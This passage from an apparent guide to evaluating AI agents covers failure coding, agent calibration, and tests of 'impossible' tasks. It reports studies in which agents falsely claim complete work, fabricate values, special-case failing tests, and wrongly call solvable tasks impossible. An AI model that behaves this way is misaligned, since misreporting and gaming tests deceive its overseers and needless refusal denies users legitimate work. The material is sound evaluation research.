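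Tool faults are harder for scanners to detect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured scanners by their F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the scanner finds most of the real cases and most of its flags are correct. On tool faults, GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.14, while the best scanner on another kind of flaw scored 0.74. This is probably because commands often fail in ordinary work, and a scanner can't distinguish a fault from a normal obstacle without information about what the designers intended. CORE-Bench, for example, deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled because setting them up is part of the task. GPT-5.4 still found about 74% of the confirmed tool faults, so it is useful for listing possible faults for a person to check.

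Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a reviewer has to read. Suppose that a fault affects 5% of runs and a human reader notices it four times out of five. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of revealing the fault, and the chance of reading 75 transcripts without noticing it is 0.96^75, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds no sign of the fault in 75 transcripts can therefore be fairly confident that it affects fewer than 5% of runs. With a scanner that catches only half of the cases, the reviewer needs about 120 transcripts. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which ten attempts at the same puzzle are not, so a reviewer should spread the sample over many tasks.

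Software for this work is freely available. Dubois and colleagues use Inspect Scout, an open-source library that searches transcripts, runs scanners and compares their labels with human ones. The British institute built it with Meridian Labs, according to *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by CAISI, the American government's centre for AI testing. Researchers used Docent, another transcript analysis tool, to examine nine benchmarks in a collection of 21,730 runs. Mohl and colleagues report that many of the failures there involved breaking the instructions.

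### Rules for coding the ending

Labels are useful only if two people reading the same transcript would assign the same one. The simplest way to get this agreement is to have them try a list of rules in order and stop at the first that fits. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses this method, so each failed run gets exactly one label. The rules for the endings that matter here could be as follows.

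| Ending | The coder chooses it when |
|---|---|
| Tool fault | Something the task depends on did not work, and the agent had no permitted way around it |
| Refusal | The model declined on grounds of safety or policy, or a filter blocked it, and no serious attempt followed |
| Wrong answer | The agent handed in a result as finished, and the verifier rejected it |
| Early stop | The agent stopped working with budget left and handed in nothing as finished |
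| Cut off | The agent was still working on the task when a limit ended the run |

When a scaffold prompts the agent to continue after it stops, the person coding the transcript should treat the agent's last serious action as the end of the run. Otherwise, every run in the British study in which the agent gave up would count as "cut off".

Two runs in HORIZON, a 2026 study of long agent tasks, show why the coder has to understand the commands. In one, the agent asked the computer to list a folder, print its location and repeat the word "test", and each command returned nothing. A working command line would have printed the word, so this looks like a tool fault. In the other, the output was also empty, but the agent had saved a list of files to a text file, which normally prints nothing on the screen. The agent took the empty screen to mean that there were no files and wrongly answered "0".

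Refusals and early stops are easy to confuse. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a message as a refusal if it contains text but no tool call and matches a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. It also counts filter notices from the model's provider. A program can apply this rule easily and consistently, but the rule could also match a message such as "I am unable to find the file", in which the model isn't objecting to anything. The study's scaffold also ends the run at the first match, so a model that would have objected once and then solved the task can't continue. Dubois and colleagues have a separate label for such cases, "partial refusal".

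A "wrong answer" may also be worth checking. In another HORIZON run, an agent working on a shop's website had to answer with the single word "Canceled". It wrote that the order was already cancelled, and the run counted as a failure. An agent that skips half the job but reports it finished gets the same code as one that made a full attempt. A separate mark for parts the agent never tried distinguishes these runs.

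Early stops can be divided further. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit* distinguishes three cases: the agent never asked for a fact it needed, it asked but left without an answer, or it had everything it needed and still did not act. In the invented invoice run, the agent never looked in the "vendor" folder, which is a different weakness from looking there and misreading what it found.

None of these codes explains why the run went wrong. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on a simulated phone in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to order food and then post a message at work. Working from screenshots alone, it reached the checkout, spent its remaining steps on a small payment control and hit the 50-step limit. When it also received a text description of the screen, it finished the whole task in 22 steps. The correct code for the first run is "cut off", but the run failed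 because the model got stuck on the payment control. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) separates endings from causes because the same underlying failure can lead an agent to give up, give an unsupported answer or search without success. *DevicesWorld* treats the earliest major deviation that shaped the rest of the run as the cause. *AgentRx* (2026) puts external blocks and connection failures in separate categories so that they don't count as the agent's mistakes. An evaluator should record the ending and the cause in separate columns.

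### How HORIZON assigns causes

HORIZON is the most detailed attempt among these studies to assign causes of failure across different kinds of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They gradually lengthened the tasks to see where the agents began to fail. Of the runs, 1,995 failed, and a model judge sorted the failures into seven categories: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, planning errors, false assumptions, forgotten constraints, accumulated earlier errors and limited memory.

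Planning errors were the largest group for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. The second-largest group was limited memory for GPT-5-mini, at 18.3%, and trouble with the environment for Claude-4-Sonnet, at 32.5%. Comparing the models requires caution because their totals partly reflect different tasks. In the breakdown by task type, the database and robot-arm tasks have only GPT runs. One chart also attributes the same results to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

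The scheme's larger drawback here is that it has no separate category for giving up. Wang and colleagues include stopping prematurely in their definition of planning errors on websites, and they also list it under false assumptions. A planning error may therefore be a bad plan that the agent carried out to the end or a reasonable one that it dropped, and the 64.9% figure doesn't separate the two.

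The researchers checked the judge on 40 failed runs, measuring agreement by kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.84 between the judge and a human expert, but only 0.61 between two human experts. Agreement with one expert can't establish that a label is correct if a second expert would often have chosen another. Forty runs across seven categories is also fewer than six per category on average, so the check gives little evidence about the rarer ones. The judge's totals give a rough picture of what goes wrong in long tasks, but an evaluator should still read the transcript of any single important failure.

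People and models agree more often on simpler questions. In *iOSWorld*, the model judge only had to decide whether a run had passed or failed, and it agreed with human raters on 89% of 128 runs (kappa 0.77). *AgentHorizon* points out that when such a judge rejects good runs, it underestimates the agent.

### Success rates when some runs were never attempted

After coding how each run ended, the evaluator has to decide how the codes affect the score. Suppose a model makes ten runs at each of ten puzzles. Of the 100 runs, 20 succeed, 50 fail after a real attempt, and 30 end without an attempt. The success rate is 20% if all runs count, or 29% if only the 70 attempted runs count.

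The 20% is the right figure for someone who wants to use this model in exactly this set-up. Using it to measure capability means counting the 30 missing attempts as demonstrated failures. The 29% leaves those runs out, but it estimates capability only if the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the others, which there is usually no reason to expect.

The missing runs may be the harder ones. Suppose six of the puzzles are easy and four are hard, and all 30 missing runs are on hard puzzles. Suppose also that the 60 easy runs produced all 20 successes and the ten attempts at hard puzzles produced none. The missing runs would probably have added very few successes, and the rate with full effort would be close to 20%. But the model may refuse because of a puzzle's wording rather than its difficulty. If all 30 missing runs were on easy puzzles, the model succeeded in 20 of its 30 attempts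 at easy puzzles, and full effort might have added about 20 successes, for a rate of 40%. Without any assumption about the missing runs, the evaluator can say only that the rate is between 20% and 50%.

How the missing runs are spread across the puzzles also matters. If the model skipped three of the ten runs on each puzzle, the evaluator still has seven attempts at every one, which is reasonable evidence about what the model can solve. If it skipped all ten runs on three puzzles, the evaluator has no evidence about whether it can solve those three, and the transcripts can't provide any.

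On one of its benchmarks, *Beyond Success Rate* deals with this by counting refused runs as failures in pass@1 and publishing the refusal rate next to it. This is good practice because readers can then calculate the success rate with or without refusals. Early stops that follow a real attempt should stay in the denominator however refusals are counted. If the model in the example had quit in all 50 of its failed attempts and the evaluator excluded those runs too, its success rate would be 100%.

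## Checking a model's own account of its difficulties

Reading transcripts takes time, so many users rely on what the agent says about its own work. Most measurements published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents understate their difficulties. Agents predict success far more often than they achieve it, and their final reports often don't mention work they left undone.

### How to score a prediction

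An agent is well calibrated if its predicted chances of success match how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed in about 70% of the runs to which it gives a 70% chance. An agent that predicts an 80% chance of success before each of 100 runs and succeeds in 30 of them overestimates its success rate by 50 percentage points.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome of each run, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. Each of the 30 successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the 70 failures contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The agent's score is therefore 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. A stated probability of 30% on every run would have scored 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

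An agent that always says 30% is perfectly calibrated here, but its estimates can't help a user decide which runs to check. Suppose it instead says 50% for half of the runs and 10% for the rest, and succeeds in 25 of the first group and five of the second. It is still calibrated, and its score improves to 0.17 because it can partly tell successes from failures. Researchers measure this ability with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for an agent that always gives the same estimate and about 0.74 for this one.

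### Predictions before, during and after a run

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. For each task, one agent wrote the code and a separate agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. The estimating agent could read the project's files but not run anything. Before the run it was given only the task and the project, during the run it was also given the work so far, and afterwards it was given the finished change.

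| Model | Mean estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the run | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates made after the run were 34 to 55 points too high and nearly useless for telling successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. The estimates made before the run had a slightly higher AUROC, between 0.53 and 0.64, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the run averaged 99%.

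Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. The exception in the table is Claude Opus 4.5 three quarters of the way through, when its estimate was ten points too low. Its estimates fell during almost every run, but by nearly as much in the failures as in the successes. An evaluator who stopped runs when the estimates fell would therefore lose many that would have succeeded.

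The estimating agent in this experiment had not done the work, so its optimism isn't evidence about whether agents hide their own trouble. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested agents on their own work. It ran five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, and after every tool call asked the model to estimate its chance of solving the task within a limit of 70 calls. All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so. Their estimates rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

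It is unclear why confidence fell during the runs in one study and rose for some models in the other, because the models, the tasks and the agent giving the estimate all differed. Each study also used only one scaffold, so neither shows whether the scaffold affects calibration.

Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that a model's willingness to attempt a task is partly separate from its stated confidence. They offered each model nine coding contracts in sequence, chosen so that it could complete about half. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. After repeated failures, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to decline about half of the contracts, while its stated estimates fell only a little. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion. If the same holds in longer work, an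 agent may give up on a task while still overrating its chances.

### What final reports leave out

An overclaim is easiest to prove when the transcript shows that the agent never did the work it reported. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each job's files fitted in the context window of every proprietary model tested. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that had read only some of the files had an obvious place to say so. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

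In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs, said nothing about the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 runs, compared with 4.6% in Anthropic's own test of coding summaries. The tests differ in their tasks and what they count, but the contrast shows that a low rate on a developer's test may not carry over to other work.

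Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. The rates of incomplete reading are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the jobs to make thorough reading demanding and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. They did this after simpler collections of files had failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

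Reports from real development sessions give a better idea of ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 of these reports against the session records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162, or 37%. Unfaithful claims include those that go beyond what the record supports, and some of these concern small matters such as a miscounted list. The study also found that, of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Genuine work and passing tests can make a false report more convincing. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project, and the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed.

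Other studies count only failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failures on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which eight models handled requests such as flight changes and refunds. The agent's last message claimed success in 36% of the failures and acknowledged the problem in 44%, while the rest were ambiguous. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether a repair had worked, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower share, but telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

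The evidence for scientific work is weaker. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models in one scaffold worked on 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research agent, in 1,602 runs. Model judges marked overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments, more often than any other fault. The requests have no reference answers, so this figure depends on the judges' opinions, and the company that sells the agent built the benchmark.

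The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so they don't form a ranking. For example, in the study by Smyth and colleagues, misleading reports make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews but 54.6% of all runs.

Overclaiming can also be rare. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked four coding agents against hidden tests over more than 500 steps of work and confirmed only 13 overclaims. In the 288 steps by Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent always ran the tests before writing its final message. After such a run, a report of passing tests is much more likely to be true than a claim to have read 240 proofs, because the agent has just seen a clear result.

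### Differences between scaffolds

The best comparison of agent scaffolds uses older models. Advani also studied runs by four models, including GPT-4o, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Each run used one of four scaffolds and could end with a status of "success" or "fail". Two of the scaffolds always recorded "success" on finishing, so their status didn't show whether the task had succeeded. In the two that sometimes recorded "fail", agents still recorded "success" in 74.9% and 77.3% of the failed runs that had a status. The scaffold therefore determined whether an agent could report failure at all, but the rate of false success reports was nearly the same in the two scaffolds that allowed it.

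Results for newer models mix the effects of the model and its scaffold, the coding tool it runs in. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Smyth et al., 2026) tested each proprietary model in its developer's own tool and all four open-weight models in Claude Code. In five of 18 runs with Google's Gemini CLI, the final message didn't match the command log, such as when it claimed that tests had passed but none had been run. Claude Code had such mismatches in two of 18 runs, and most of the 14 configurations had none. The difference between Gemini CLI and Claude Code may come from their models rather than the tools, and 18 runs each are too few to estimate precise rates.

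Smyth and colleagues ran a controlled test of one part of the set-up, the use of subagents (helper agents with their own context windows). In a further 1,200 runs with six models, they required the models to hand parts of the review to subagents in 600 runs and forbade it in the other 600. The number of incomplete reviews was 342 without subagents and 195 with them, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, because the agents finished more of the work. There is still no controlled comparison of complete scaffolds for recent models.

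### Did the agent notice the problem?

An agent may fail to notice a difficulty, notice it but leave it out of the report, or mention it where the reader will miss it. Better tests help in the first case. In the second, the agent needs a reason or an instruction to report what it knows. In the third, it only has to move the admission to where the reader will see it.

Agents often fail to notice problems because their own checks are poor. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to software in stages, 52.9% of stages passed the hidden tests when the agent's own final tests had passed, compared with 47.9% when they had failed. An agent's truthful report that its tests pass can therefore give almost no information about whether the feature works. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar problem with business software that rejected badly formed commands but accepted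 poor business decisions. The agent almost always reported success.

A clear error message makes a model much less likely to misreport a tool failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for not having one. When the tool reported "ok" but had blacked out the value, the model did one or the other in 45.3% of cases. The model could see that the value was missing in both situations, so having the evidence in its context isn't enough for a model to act on it.

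This limits what a transcript can prove about whether a model noticed a problem. In the logs published with *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a search returns "No results found!" and the agent still gives a confident answer. In *AgentSWE* (2026), Qwen3.6 said that the research agent it had built was complete and validated, one round after a judge told it that the citations did not match. That warning was explicit and recent, so Qwen3.6 is unlikely to have missed it, though it could have.

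A model's reasoning text can help show whether it concealed a failure or persuaded itself that there was none. In Advani's failed runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This looks more like self-persuasion than concealment. If an agent wrote in its reasoning that the refund had failed and then told the customer it had gone through, that would be good evidence that the agent noticed the failure and did not report it. Developers may withhold the reasoning, and its absence isn't evidence for either explanation.

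Asking a model directly after a task shows whether it can state the problem. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Claude models coding tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. In 55 runs the model passed anyway by adding code that handled the faulty test as a special case. Ghosh then asked it for a final report on what it had changed and anything the user should know, and all 55 reports disclosed the special case. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it during the work in any of their 52 runs. They had mostly written no visible text, and nobody had asked them for a report before the run ended, so their silence isn't evidence that they meant to hide anything.

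Greenblatt's agents also tended to admit gaps when asked, but that question named the possible fault, while Ghosh's did not. Ghosh's result still doesn't hold for every kind of omission, since Smyth and colleagues also asked for a report on scope and usually got a misleading one. Perhaps a model can more easily recall a trick it wrote into the code than a file it never opened.

A person or model that took no part in the work can review the report against the transcript. This shows whether the report omits a problem that appears in the transcript, but not whether the agent noticed it. More specific instructions can help the reviewer. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the record and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With a detailed checklist, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The same team wrote the checklist and the reference labels, so part of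 the gain may come from telling the model how the team defines an unfaithful claim.

Badly placed admissions are the least studied of these faults. In one overclaim in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex CLI claimed to have completed the work but said in the same message that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. A hurried reader could easily notice only the claim of completion. Smyth and colleagues counted an admission as honest if it appeared in either the final message or the saved report, so their rates exclude disclosures that are merely hard to find. To test for misplaced admissions, one reviewer could read only the message that the user normally reads while another reads everything the agent delivered, and both could then list what remains to be done. Any problem that only the second reviewer lists was reported in the wrong place.

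### Asking for a more honest account

Where in the run an agent states its confidence seems to matter little, and the wording and the incentives matter more. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared confidence figures given inside each tool call, in the agent's text and in response to a separate request after each step. All three showed the same trend.

Kaddour and colleagues got lower estimates by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs. The ordinary reviewer gave one small repair an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would drop the new information and gave the repair a 25% chance, and it failed. Across all failed tasks, the share with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, estimates fell almost equally for successes and failures, by 11 and 12 points, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. For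 the Gemini and Claude models, estimates fell more for failures, as a user would want, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

Asking a model to compete for work makes its reports of its own confidence less accurate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested an agent on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, the agent reported 82.2% confidence on average but answered 72.6% of the questions correctly. That 9.6-point gap doubled to 19.2 points in a game that gave the agent an incentive to be chosen for the task. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. An evaluator should therefore avoid suggesting that the confidence a model reports will decide whether it gets the job or passes the test.

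Giving the model an explicit way to report failure had the largest effect. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the model was instructed to write a line with "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction also makes models report failure when a tool has worked. Some answers also gave a false explanation after a correct "FAILED" line.

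Asking an agent to report its difficulties honestly could change its work as well as its report. An agent that expects to list its difficulties might check more carefully, or it might stop sooner because it now has an acceptable way to stop. The existing evidence is indirect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for a confidence figure left accuracy unchanged, but the tasks were short questions, where a model has little opportunity to give up. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) is closer to agent work. In a task with missing data, the researchers removed instructions that discouraged agents from stopping or reporting failure. The agents made up data about as often as before, but the share of runs in which they did so without disclosing it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%.

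To test properly whether asking for a difficulty report changes an agent's work, an evaluator could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the request, and compare success rates, tool calls and early stops. If about half of the runs succeed, 200 independent runs with the request and 200 without would measure the difference in success rates to within about ten percentage points, and 800 of each would measure it to within about five. An evaluator who can't run this test can ask after the work is over and the model no longer has any tools, as Ghosh did, so that the question can't affect the work.

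## Testing whether a task called impossible really is

When an agent reports that a task is impossible, the report alone rarely shows whether this is true. Researchers can measure how far to trust such reports by testing agents on tasks known to be solvable and on copies made unsolvable by removing something the solution depends on, such as a tool, a file or a permission.

The invoice program would make a simple pair. In the solvable version, the date library is in the "vendor" folder, and in the impossible version, the folder is empty. An agent could wrongly call the solvable version impossible, or it could carry on or report success on the impossible one. Researchers have to count both errors, because an agent could avoid the first by never calling a task impossible, or the second by always doing so.

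The agent also has to get far enough to find the obstacle. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses office tasks whose last step refers to a field that doesn't exist, and it discards runs in which the agent failed before that step. The twin must be unsolvable, too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes that any success an agent reports on an impossible task must come from an unintended shortcut, but this holds only if the researchers haven't overlooked a solution.

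### Agents that continue without the tools they need

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically built 1,036 tasks meant to be unsolvable. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed set of tools, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run of a task. Two people checked a sample of 283 altered tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were unsolvable. Of the exceptions that were explained, most still had a tool that could substitute for the missing one. One task, for example, had lost its dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine.

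Nine models then attempted the twins, with instructions to judge first whether the available tools were enough and, if not, to reply with "STOP" and the missing capability. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the false continue rate still ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. It would probably have been higher without the instruction to check. Runs that continued and failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped in time. GPT-5.5 averaged about 6,000 tokens when it continued and failed, and about 1,300 when it stopped in time.

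Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of the runs that continued, and in 91 of them the model had given an answer without calling any of the required tools, so these agents weren't necessarily persistent. They suspect that models remembered answers from public benchmarks. It's unclear how often this happened, because the paper's counts of unsolvable tasks "correctly completed" are identical to its counts of false continues. If both counts were right, there would have been no failed runs for the cost comparison.

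The study doesn't report how often the models said "STOP" on the solvable originals. This omission matters most for its best result, the drop in the false continue rate to between 2.6% and 19.6% when one model planned the work and another carried it out. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the unsolvable twins when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran these pairs only on unsolvable tasks, so a planner that was too quick to call tasks impossible would have scored just as well.

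### A planning study that counts both errors

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) also measured false impossibility claims. It used 50 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds, of which 40 were solvable. The other ten were solvable puzzles changed slightly so that no plan could work, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. The models read the puzzles in ordinary language. A formal version of each puzzle, hidden from the models, was used to check whether an action was allowed and whether any plan existed.

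GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite attempted every puzzle once under each of nine set-ups, for a total of 1,800 runs. In 32 of the 360 runs on unsolvable puzzles (8.9%), the models correctly said that no plan existed. They wrongly said so in one of the 1,440 runs on solvable puzzles.

This result counts against the view that models give up too readily. The models failed in about 970 of the solvable runs and could have called the puzzle impossible each time. In nearly all of these runs, they instead made an attempt that broke a rule or missed the goal. A model inclined to call hard tasks impossible should also have identified more of the unsolvable ones, if only by luck. The high false continue rates in the study by Cheng and colleagues are further evidence against this view.

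However, neither study used tasks like the large projects in which users have seen agents give up. Of the 40 solvable puzzles, 35 can be solved in fewer than 30 actions, and three of the five kinds are textbook problems with known solution methods. A model has little reason to doubt that such a puzzle can be solved. Cheng and colleagues also used short tasks, with no run longer than ten turns, and kept only those that all three of their strong models had solved.

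The rules of the planning study also gave the model few chances to give up. In two thirds of the runs, it wrote a complete plan without trying any of it. In the rest, it acted step by step, and the first forbidden action ended the run. This happened in about two thirds of the solvable cases. Greenblatt's agents tended to quit after a long stretch without progress, but a model in the planning study rarely had the chance to get stuck.

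The researchers chose models that had not been trained to reason at length. Reasoning models may recognise more dead ends. The paper cites an earlier study in which o1-preview identified 27% of unsolvable block-stacking puzzles as impossible. We can't tell from this experiment whether such models also make more false claims.

### How often a claim of impossibility is right

The chance that a model is right when it calls a task impossible depends on its two error rates and on how many tasks are unsolvable. Let *p* be the share of tasks that are unsolvable, *d* the share of unsolvable tasks that the model calls impossible, and *f* the share of solvable tasks that it calls impossible. The chance that the model is right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the planning study, *d* is 32/360, or 8.9%, and *f* is 1/1,440, or about 0.07%.

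If a model with these rates attempts 100,000 tasks, half of them unsolvable, it makes about 4,444 correct claims of impossibility and 35 false ones, so about 99% of its claims are right. If only 1% of the tasks are unsolvable, it makes about 89 correct claims on the 1,000 unsolvable tasks and 69 false ones on the 99,000 solvable tasks. Only about 56% of its claims are then right, even though the model's rates haven't changed.

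The 56% is also very uncertain, because *f* is estimated from a single event. With one event in 1,440 runs, the 95% confidence interval for *f* is about 0.002% to 0.39%. At the upper end, a claim of impossibility would be right only 19% of the time when 1% of tasks are unsolvable, but 96% of the time when half are. The true uncertainty is larger, since the runs share the same 40 puzzles and four models.

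A model that recognises more impossible tasks can be less reliable when it calls a task impossible. In *MEGA-GUI* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether an instruction could be carried out on a given screen. The version with the fewest false rejections recognised 68.5% of the 54 impossible instructions and rejected 3.3% of the 510 possible ones. Another version recognised 78.0% of the impossible instructions but also rejected more possible ones. At the first version's rates, a claim that a task is impossible would be right about 95% of the time if half the tasks were impossible, but only 17% of the time if 1% were.

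### False claims on more realistic tasks

The false-claim rate may be far higher on long and hard tasks than in the planning study. In *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark where agents carry out tasks on websites, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, mainly because of a hint in its instructions that was meant to help it identify impossible ones. At that rate, if 1% of tasks were impossible and the model recognised all of them, only about 2% of its claims that a task is impossible would be right.

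Newer models seem to handle such hints better. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, paired ordinary screen instructions with faulty ones, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. Without a warning, GPT-5 correctly stopped on 4.4% of the instructions that contradicted themselves and 1.1% of those that contradicted the screen. When the prompt told it to check feasibility first, these rates rose to 50.6% and 48.4%, while its success on ordinary instructions stayed at 76.2%. The same prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on ordinary instructions by 2.5 percentage points.

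Most of that benchmark tests only the next action, so the agent hasn't yet struggled with anything. Huang and colleagues also ran 50 longer tasks in which the conflict appeared after several steps, but only with a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It stopped correctly on 2% of them without the feasibility prompt and on 12% with it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested twelve models on 300 cases in which an important tool returned an error but a substitute was available. Each model refused to continue in at most 2.0% of these cases. The researchers also made 400 unsolvable cases from 100 solvable ones. How often models detected the problem depended heavily on the kind of obstacle, so a single detection rate can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly refused 72% of the tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 16% of those from which a necessary tool had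 been removed.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful measurement on realistic tasks in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. They gave GPT-5.5 command-line tasks and blocked variants of them. One variant asked for the recovery of eleven records when only five had ever existed. Automated searches then adjusted the scaffold, but not the model, to improve the results. One search rewarded the agent only for stopping correctly on blocked tasks, and another also rewarded it for completing solvable ones.

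The researchers ran both resulting scaffolds three times on 45 solvable tasks that the searches had not used. With the scaffold tuned only for stopping, the agent abandoned six of the 135 runs (4.4%) as impossible, compared with one (0.7%) with the scaffold tuned on both. The success rates were 55.6% and 63.7%, so false claims of impossibility account for about 10% and 2% of the failures, respectively. Both abandonment rates are well above the 0.07% in the planning study, but the model, tasks and instructions all differ, so task length may not be the reason.

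The same paper shows why a test must include solvable tasks. On a customer service benchmark, tuning only for correct stops left the score on 32 new blocked tasks at eight, while the number of new solvable tasks completed fell from 19 to nine out of 32. The researchers ran each task only once, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Computer-use benchmarks with infeasible tasks also show few false claims of impossibility. The feasibility check in *CURA* wrongly refused none of the 334 feasible tasks, which makes a false-claim rate above about 1% unlikely under those conditions. But the check ran before the agent started work, so the agent had not yet failed at anything. The check also let through seven impossible tasks. On four of them, the agent later concluded in its reasoning that the task was infeasible, but carried on because it had been instructed not to question the check.

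A model that rarely makes false claims of impossibility may still often stop early. The agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* quit after four turns without ever calling its task impossible. None of these tests uses projects as large as Greenblatt's. To fill this gap, an evaluator could choose long projects that the model has completed at least once, make a second version of each by removing a precondition that matters only late in the work, and run both versions many times. The evaluator should count silent stops separately from claims of impossibility.

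### Checking a single claim

An evaluator with a single claim of impossibility can start by looking for the evidence behind it. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) describes a scaffold that inspects the machine before the agent acts and may end a task as infeasible only with evidence. An evaluator can apply the same standard when reading a transcript. A claim like "the last test cannot pass" is hard to check, but "there is no copy of the library on this machine" can be checked by searching the folders. If the agent never searched them, its claim has little support.

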